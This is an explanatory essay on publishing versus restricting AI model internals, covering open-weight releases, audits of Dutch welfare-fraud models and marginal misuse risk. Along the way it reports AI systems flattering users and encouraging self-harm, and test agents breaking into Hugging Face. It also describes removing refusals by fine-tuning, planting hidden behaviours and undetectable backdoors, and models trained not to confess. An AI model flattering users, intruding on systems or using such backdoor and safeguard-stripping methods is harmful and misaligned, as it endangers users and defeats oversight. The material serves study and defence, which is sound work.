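# Publishing or restricting knowledge of how advanced AI systems work

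## The parts of an AI system and who can see them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, large computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The company that trains a network decides how much of it others can see. It can keep the network on its own servers and sell the answers, post the trained network online for anyone to download, or choose one of several options in between.

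How much access companies should give to the inner workings of their AI models has been a policy question since at least October 2023. That month, a White House executive order asked for views on models that anyone can download, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the question remains because the same access can help people with very different aims. A lab could use it to check whether a hiring model treats women fairly, and a criminal could use it to remove the safeguards from a model that can write malware.

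### What a developer can publish

The term *model internals* covers everything that determines how an AI system works, and a developer can publish most of the pieces separately.

The *architecture* is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and what kinds of input it takes. A reader who has only the architecture can estimate what the model costs to run and could build an empty copy, but the copy would do nothing useful without the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. There are billions of them, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines with nobody watching. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and this can take as little as a few hours on one high-end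 graphics chip. And they can read the internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer, which researchers study to learn why a model answered as it did.

*Code* for training matters most, because it shows what the developer did and lets a reader with the data and enough hardware do it again. Developers rarely share it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that, as a result, outside teams struggle to reproduce a developer's results or to test a system under conditions the developer did not choose.

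To find out whose work went into a model, a reader needs the *training data*, since nobody can read a list of sources off the weights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that without some account of the data, copyright holders cannot check whether AI companies respect their wishes, and privacy watchdogs cannot tell whether a model learned from sensitive records. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish at least a summary. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, but they found five from other developers. Four passed their assessment, and the one for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks, which shows that developers can produce an adequate summary.

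*Training methods* are the stages of training, the aim of each stage, and the choice of which documents to remove beforehand. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe experiments in which removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data produced models that knew much less about it. One attempt with gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model family, did not work. It is hard to say why, because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it. Publishing the full training methods would help explain the failure, but it would also help a rival build a similar model.

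*Evaluation results*, the scores a model gets on tests of skill or danger, let readers compare models without access to them. The scores are less useful without the test questions and code, because outsiders can't repeat the test, and less useful still if the model saw the questions in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen large developers it examined adequately disclosed this overlap between training and test data.

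There are also *research findings* about how models work inside, such as which pattern of activations goes along with refusing a request. A finding like that fits in a few pages, and a reader may be able to apply it to models its discoverers never studied. Someone studying refusals can use it to work out why they fail, while someone who has the weights and wants to stop the model from refusing can use it to find what to remove. Knowledge of this sort is called *dual-use* because it can serve both protective and harmful ends.

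Which parts someone needs depends on what they want to do. In CSET's example, training data may help explain a model's outputs, while building a replica takes nearly everything on the list.

### From a chat window to a full download

Some models are available only to the developer's own staff. Others are open to outside users through a chat window, where a user types and the model replies. An API goes further by letting a customer's software send requests automatically, by the thousands if needed. Chat windows and ordinary APIs give outsiders only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can oversee the changes. Help Net Security reports that API release was the most common kind in 2025 among the models that Stanford tracks.

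*White-box access* is the ability to examine a model's weights and activations and to run modified versions of the model. A developer can give a few chosen inspectors this access without handing over a copy, which is a form of *structured access*. The developer can also give everyone this access by releasing the weights for download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*.

People often call such models open source, usually wrongly. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and pass on the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science it also means open data and methods. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written a definition for AI that keeps to this fuller meaning. None of the sixteen notable open releases compared for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came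 with the data recipe that this definition requires. Some models are released in full, however. The research institute AI2 publishes its OLMo models with the training data, training code and evaluation methods, and the public consortium behind the Swiss national model released its weights, data and code.

Someone with only the weights is roughly like someone with only a compiled program. They can run and patch it, but they cannot rebuild it or see what went into it.

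Many open-weight models also come with a licence that forbids certain uses, a restriction that open-source rules do not allow. The effect of these licences is doubtful. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

### Why nobody can recall a release

If a developer learns after release that a closed model does something dangerous, it can withdraw that version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could make that model harder to find by taking down its own page, but it could not withdraw the copies people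 had already downloaded.

Safeguards are also weaker when a model's weights are public. Developers of closed models filter out harmful requests and can ban users who keep making them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove them. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken the safety training by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else.

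Some see permanence as a benefit, though. A business that builds on a closed model has to start over when the provider retires it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the benefits of open weights that providers cannot change or withdraw a model their users rely on.

### The two arguments

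The case for publishing goes like this:

1. People outside a company can test a model's internals in ways the company did not think of, or did not want to try.
2. Some of them will find faults that the company missed or kept quiet about.
3. Once a fault is public, the developer can fix it and everyone else can guard against it.
4. So publication makes AI systems safer and fairer.

And the case for holding back:

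1. A capable model can help a person do harm, for example by breaking into computer networks.
2. Whoever holds the weights holds that capability and can strip out the safeguards.
3. Some of the people who download a popular model will want to do harm, and nobody can take their copies back.
4. So publishing a capable enough model leads to harm that restriction would have prevented.

Everything in both lists, including the conclusions, can be true at once. A single release can both expose faults and help criminals, and the dispute is then about how much it does of each. The case for release is weakened by the fact that a fix reaches only the next version, while every copy already released keeps the fault. The case for restriction depends on the release's *marginal risk*, which is the harm it adds beyond what criminals could already do with a search engine or another model.

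It also matters which models people have in mind. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a passage that CSET quotes, accepts that open-sourcing has done a lot of good but worries about some highly capable models of the near future. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, considers proprietary systems a greater danger in the short term than any catastrophe people imagine from the misuse of open ones.

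### The same file on both sides

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a download in June 2026, and within weeks both camps had evidence from it.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

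In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted AI help to fight off the attack, but closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that it had to turn to a Chinese open-weight model. That model was GLM-5.2. On this account, the lack of refusals that alarmed SaferAI was what the defenders needed.

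Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because a ransomware gang changes its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. One rescue does not settle who is right, but the episode does bear on the case for publishing. Outsiders quickly found the fault and reported it publicly, but this did not fix the copies people had already downloaded, because Z.ai can add protections only to its own hosted service.

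### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, though OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss and Google those of Gemma. Meta, formerly the main American advocate of open weights, now publishes the weights of only some of its models. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open for download but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, lead the open-weight field, and Mistral is the main European developer of open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight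 models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026. Chinese developers built seven of the eight.

The best open-weight models trailed the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On the index, the average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

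Four months looks like the low end for the gap between open and closed models. The "not significantly better" standard is generous, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. If Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that closed labs do not always release their best work, both of which would make the estimate too low.

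AISI estimated in July 2026 that, in hacking skills alone, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. On seventy short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when the open models AISI tested trailed by six to ten months.

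The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may not stay narrow. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their two figures do not establish a trend. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar skills become available without safeguards.

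The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies explain about their models. Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile it, scoring each company on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and code; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. In the latest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged just under 41 points. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

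The average had been 58 a year before. It fell partly because the team rewrote the indicators and set stricter standards, and because only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

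Developers of open-weight models score higher on average than closed developers, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, average 30, a little below the average for closed developers. Whether a company releases its weights is one of the hundred indicators.

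## What outsiders can verify by looking inside

Low transparency scores matter only if outsiders would do something useful with what companies hold back. The case for publishing depends on three premises: that a system's internals reveal faults that don't show in its outputs, that outsiders have the skill and motive to look for those faults, and that what they find leads to a correction.

Two welfare-fraud models from Dutch cities are good test cases because journalists examined the inner workings of both. The models are far smaller than a chatbot, so it is easier to see which kind of access revealed which fault.

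### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a fraud risk score between 0 and 1. Each year, officials investigated roughly the thousand people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, while others got a home visit from investigators who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

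Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom, examined the inner workings of the model with the magazine WIRED. Getting the material took nearly two years, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. After a freedom-of-information request, the city sent the training code, a list of the inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Over the following year it also released the trained model file, by which time it faced a possible court case. It refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The reporters found the training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes, in the page's source code, where the city had left them by mistake.

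The model was a *gradient boosting machine* made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree used up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, to arrive at a number. Each new tree corrected for errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combined all the numbers into a risk score. Because the reporters had the file, they could run the model themselves by entering 315 facts about a person and getting back a score.

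They first scored the real records and counted who landed in the top tenth, the city's own cut-off for high risk. This shows which groups the model flagged most, but not why. For example, women might score higher only because the women in the data were younger. To isolate the effect of gender, they then made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both, so any difference in scores between the copies comes from gender alone.

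In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Parents were over-represented in the first test by a factor of almost 1.7, but having one child raised the figure by only 9% when nothing else changed. Most of the over-representation came from characteristics that often accompany having children, such as a past relationship.

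Several personal characteristics can together put someone at risk of investigation, even if that person has done nothing suspicious. The Pulitzer Center's copy of *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article published by WIRED and Lighthouse, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranks 16,815th, counting from the least suspicious person, and anyone above 27,000 is at risk of investigation. Being a woman instead would add 4,542 places, having two children 2,134, being single after a long relationship 3,267, and having trouble paying the bills 1,959. Together, these changes put the imaginary single mother in 28,717th place.

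Both of Lighthouse Reports' tests only fed records to the model and read the scores it returned, although Lighthouse contrasts its inside-out experiment with tests that look only at inputs and outputs. The reporters could have run both tests through a query service, without access to the model's internals, provided they also knew the 315 inputs and had realistic records to send.

The code, documents and data revealed other faults that nobody could have worked out from the scores. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised a person's score more than anything else did. When a caseworker wrote a comment about someone, the system stored a 1 whatever the comment said, so praise counted the same as criticism. The city's code also contained a test for bias that the city admits it never ran, although it says it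 ran similar ones.

The reporters could show that the model treated women differently, but not whether it was more often wrong about them, because the records did not include the result of each investigation and the city would not supply it. Women on welfare in Rotterdam may have broken the rules more often, or the model may have learned the pattern from investigators who had simply acted on more tips about women.

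### Plenty of motive, little access

Skill and motive were not what held back the reporters. They had asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them this much.

*It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes American reporters and lawyers having the same trouble. Michigan's unemployment office ran a fraud-detection system that was wrong 93% of the time and denied benefits to tens of thousands of eligible people. Ten years after the system's launch, a lawyer for some of them still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. Agencies often refuse requests by calling the information a trade secret.

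But outsiders would not inspect every system they could access. Feathers admits that journalists will never investigate every fraud-detection algorithm. Even in Rotterdam, a full public account of the model came six years after its first use. The second premise is therefore safe to assume only for systems that attract attention.

### Would people game a published model?

Officials could give a better reason for refusing than trade secrets. If people know what raises their score, some will change their behaviour or their answers, and the model will stop flagging the people it is supposed to flag.

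This works only if a cheat can change an input, or lie about it undetected, while still breaking the rules. Many of Rotterdam's inputs don't allow that. Nobody can choose to be older, and a person who passes a Dutch exam to lower their score has actually learned Dutch. Caseworkers' own impressions made up 54 of the 315 inputs. But the model also used the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city, and anyone could lie about the first or change the second. So the objection has some force, especially against models that rely on what people report about themselves.

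A city can limit gaming by also picking some people for investigation at random, as Rotterdam did, because nobody can game a random draw. Rotterdam agreed to hand over its model in autumn 2022, after it had stopped using it, but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. Releasing only retired models avoids most of the gaming problem, although it doesn't help someone the current model has just flagged. Neither Dutch investigation measured gaming, so the size of the effect is a guess.

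### Amsterdam hands over its model

Amsterdam set out to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model, Smart Check, used 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age, and a type of algorithm whose workings are fairly easy to follow. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately.

Amsterdam could not hand over the records of real applicants, because European data protection law forbids it. Instead, the reporters wrote tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the reporters got back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The totals included how often the model was right and wrong about each group. Rotterdam had refused to reveal this, so on this point the reporters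 learned more in Amsterdam, even though they had the raw data only in Rotterdam.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the city's first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
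| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three lines show worse results for non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a worse result for Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them is more likely to be a mistake. If the two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing the gap on one line opens a gap on another, and a better model would not change that. Outsiders with access to the internals can calculate all four lines, but somebody still has to decide which one matters. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

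The city then tried to remove the bias by changing how much weight each past case had in training. This mostly worked on the earlier test data. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city ended the project in November 2023.

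This is a problem for the first premise. The city had all the model's internals, a model designed to be easy to read, and advice from academics and consultants, yet it still expected a fair result. It discovered the unfairness by running the model on new people and checking the answers. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, goes further, arguing that nobody can really establish discrimination until it has happened.

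Outsiders seem not to have needed the model file to find the bias in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that people could have spotted it before launch from the categories the city fed into the model. A city can easily publish that list, and anyone reading it could see that "has not passed the Dutch exam" will mostly pick out migrants.

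The outsiders in Amsterdam found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that the adjustment that helped migrants had made this worse. The city had never checked how the model treated parents. One weakness of the arrangement was that the reporters had to trust the totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the analysis.

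### Who fixes what outsiders find

Of the three premises, the one about correction has the least support from the Dutch cases. Rotterdam stopped using its model in 2021, more than a year before the journalists published. A companion article republished by the Pulitzer Center attributes the pause to government-backed auditors, who had found that some of the data could bias the results and that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Some later accounts, including the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), credit the journalists with the shutdown, but the dates in the original reporting rule that out. The auditors did their work without anyone publishing the model, an approach discussed in the section on inspection without publication.

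The journalists corrected the public record. In 2021 a Rotterdam councillor insisted that the algorithm had no bias in its input or output, but after their investigation the city accepted that the findings were valid.

Amsterdam responded by dropping the model, Smart Check, and leaving the job to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check told the reporters that returning to a biased process was also a decision.

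A withdrawn system can stay in use under another name. The Netherlands phased out an older fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found several municipalities still using separate software with exactly the same scoring. The outside investigation was useful because the official correction had not reached every municipality. Exposing such a problem can lead to a fix only if someone with power over the system wants one.

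### Faults that queries miss

The reporters could run every record they had through the Rotterdam model. Nobody can test a language model as thoroughly, because it has too many possible inputs.

Suppose a model behaves well except when a prompt contains one particular string of eight tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models work with. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3.9 × 10³⁷ possible strings, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take more than 10²⁴ years. Using thousand-token prompts would shorten the search only about a thousandfold, since each contains 993 overlapping strings of eight. An auditor who sends random queries therefore has almost no chance of finding the fault, even though whoever planted it can trigger it with a single query.

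This is an extreme case of the problem described in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try. A developer who knows their tests can also game them by training the model to pass without fixing the fault, which reverses the gaming objection.

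White-box access gives the auditor other ways to search for inputs that make the model fail. One is to use *gradients*, which measure how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. An auditor can follow gradients step by step towards such an input instead of guessing. They would not help much with an eight-token password where seven correct tokens have no more effect than none, but with many real weaknesses the output changes gradually as the input gets closer to one that causes a failure.

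A second method is to alter the model's activations directly, which may trigger a fault more easily than searching for the rare sentence that would set it off. A third is to fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples and see whether an ability that safety training seemed to remove comes back.

Access to activations can also provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only chat with the model can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but may miss the topic where they differ. With access to the activations, the auditor can try to train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers, although another classifier might succeed.

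Some faults are visible only in the training data, documentation and internal test results, which the paper calls *outside-the-box* information. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Downloadable weights can also help people test models whose weights are secret. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 against an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Criminals can use the same method to attack closed models.

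Black-box tests are still useful. An auditor can use the same tests on models built in quite different ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any informative audit because it produces evidence about how the system actually behaves. In the Amsterdam pilot, for example, checking the model's flags on live applications against the facts exposed the new bias.

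### Auditing models with planted faults

To test whether looking inside a model helps auditors, researchers can hide a fault in it and ask an auditor to find it. Two 2026 studies did this with AI agents as the auditors.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, including models trained not to confess to them. The researchers had an agent investigate the models with different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded with each. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

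This is evidence against the first premise, but there are two ways to read it. The internals may have held little that good prompting could not bring out, or the information may have been there but the agent could not use it. The second reading has some support, because some tools in the same study did well when tested alone but did not improve the agent's performance. Models that had learned a planted behaviour from synthetic documents were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

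*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when prompting is enough. In the study, an auditing agent tried to identify biases that had been planted in a set of models. The agent could question the models and could also use two turns to request readings from three tools that examine a model's internals. Black-box auditing, which doesn't use such tools, tended to work better on models that put their bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

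So questioning a model works well when its answers tend to reveal its faults. The case for looking inside is strongest for models whose answers don't, but the tools still need to improve on those models. Both studies used faults that researchers had deliberately introduced, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

*AuditBench* released its models and auditing agent, so others can now test new white-box tools on the same hidden faults.

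### Having the code is not the same as understanding it

A reader could in principle go through all 500 trees in Rotterdam's model by hand, but the effect of a single input would still be hard to state. Men and women go down different branches with different questions, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. A language model has billions of weights instead of readable questions, and researchers have to infer what the weights do from experiments.

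The legal paper *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), by Joshua Kroll and others, argues a related point, that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Rotterdam's training code, for example, describes how to build a model, but a mother on welfare could not have learned from the code alone why the city had picked her, because that depended on the data.

The claim that code isn't necessary depends on *invariants*, facts about a program that hold for every input. A city could require, for example, that two applicants who differ only in gender always get the same score. If engineers design the system so that they can prove this, an overseer can check the proof while the rest of the system stays secret. Such a proof is stronger evidence than the reporters could get from their tests, which covered only the records they had or could make up.

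But an invariant rules out only the kinds of unfairness that its writers thought of. Amsterdam left gender and nationality out of its model, so changing either one could not directly change a score, yet the model still wrongly flagged some groups more than others. The disparity came from who applied and from the past investigations used to train the model. Proofs can replace disclosure when everyone agrees beforehand on what to prove, but open-ended inspection is still needed to look for faults that nobody thought to rule out.

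Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also rejects the idea that software is too mysterious for anyone to be held responsible for it, and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. That is a fair answer to an official who blames the computer, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to interpret a particular network's weights.

### Backdoors that no inspector can detect

An inspector with the weights, the training data and perfect tools would still miss some faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm delivers an accurate model that contains a hidden mechanism, called a *backdoor*, and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as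 to the last digits of the loan amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

The first theorem concerns black-box access. The firm adds a small routine to the model that treats part of each input as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine takes over the output, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, and no efficient algorithm can detect it by sending queries.

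White-box access might help here, because the construction isn't designed to hide the signature-checking routine. An inspector who noticed the routine would have good reason to reject the model, but still could not find any input that triggers the backdoor.

The second theorem covers inspectors who can see everything. It applies to one particular training method, *random Fourier features*, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. For an input x made up of d numbers, the network's answer is

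sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ ) ) )

To compute ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, the network multiplies each number in x by the matching number in gᵢ and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer.

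The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem. If this assumption holds, then for any distribution of data and any ε greater than 0, there is a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, even with complete access to the classifier. (A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.) For an input of d numbers, using the backdoor changes about d^ε of them and moves the input a distance of about d^ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.25, d^ε is 10.

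Even with the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used, the inspector could not tell whether the trainer had chosen those numbers honestly without solving the lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for single-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, another common type, under a different hardness assumption.

The white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer whose random numbers stay as the trainer drew them. Developers of large language models train every layer, so the result does not show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a chatbot. Whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive that kind of training was an open question in the paper. The signature-based backdoor can survive it, because the firm can build the network so that further training leaves the weights unchanged.

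A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. The buyer can run the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and average the answers, which masks small secret changes to the input. This fails if whoever planted the backdoor knows how much the copies will be altered and designs the backdoor accordingly. The buyer can also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the firm used them. That works when the firm only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the buyer also relies on the firm's expertise to design the training. Someone who downloads a finished open-weight model can't supply the random numbers, because the developer has already drawn them.

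## What would-be misusers gain from published weights

Someone who downloads a model has to trust that its developer hid nothing in it. The main argument for withholding weights starts from the opposite worry, that the person downloading the model is the one who means harm. It has four premises:

1. The model can help with something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a hospital's network or producing a dangerous virus.
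2. The safeguards that stop it from helping do not survive release.
3. The people who want this help can't get it as easily anywhere else.
4. Nothing else stops them, such as a lack of money, materials or practical skill.

If all four are true, publishing the weights leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened. If any is false, the harm either doesn't happen or would have happened anyway.

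How well the premises hold depends on the kind of harm. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a downloadable image generator, people found it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a newsletter article from December 2025, notes that the model was eventually withdrawn but copies still circulate. The fourth premise is easy to satisfy here, because the image is itself the harm and making one takes little more than a computer. A biological weapon also takes a laboratory, supplies and skilled people, so even good advice from a model may change very little. Hacking is somewhere in between, since an attacker needs no laboratory but does need a vulnerable target.

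### Safeguards that survive a download

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which limits what a developer gains by making an open-weight model safer. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version. But the improvements depended on safeguards that a malicious user with enough technical knowledge could get around, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

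A developer could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they used an automatic filter to remove documents about biological threats from the training data. The filtered models knew much less about these threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

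They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after the main training. So the second premise isn't true of every safeguard. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, whereas someone attacking a filtered model has to supply that knowledge and pay for the training.

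An easier way around the filter, though, is to supply the missing information. When the researchers put it into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, and a model with a search tool could find such information for itself. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know what to look for, and much less against those who already have the right papers and want help understanding them.

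The models in the study were also far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter left in. The unsuccessful attempt with gpt-oss is a reason not to assume the result carries over.

Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out, because a programmer repairing a security hole needs to know much of what an attacker knows. Alibaba and Tencent have still released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The important test for such models, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is whether the abilities stay reduced when someone else trains the model further.

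### Marginal risk

The third premise concerns a misuser's alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the case against open models should depend on their marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology.

Suppose that people attempting some harmful task succeed 5% of the time with web search, 6% with a closed model and 8% with an open one. Releasing the open model accounts only for the increase over what people could achieve without it. If the closed model is already available, that increase is 2 percentage points, or 20 more successes per 1,000 attempts. Compared with web search alone, it is 3 points.

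The marginal risk of releasing a model can change within a month. If another company has published a model in that time that also gives an 8% success rate, the release adds no risk on this measure.

Success rates don't measure how many people try. With a closed model, bans and the fear of getting caught may deter some people. If publishing the weights raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate from 6% to 8%, successes would double from 60 to 120. A study that compared only success rates would miss most of that increase.

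Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. A researcher has to:

1. say exactly who might do what;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. give evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

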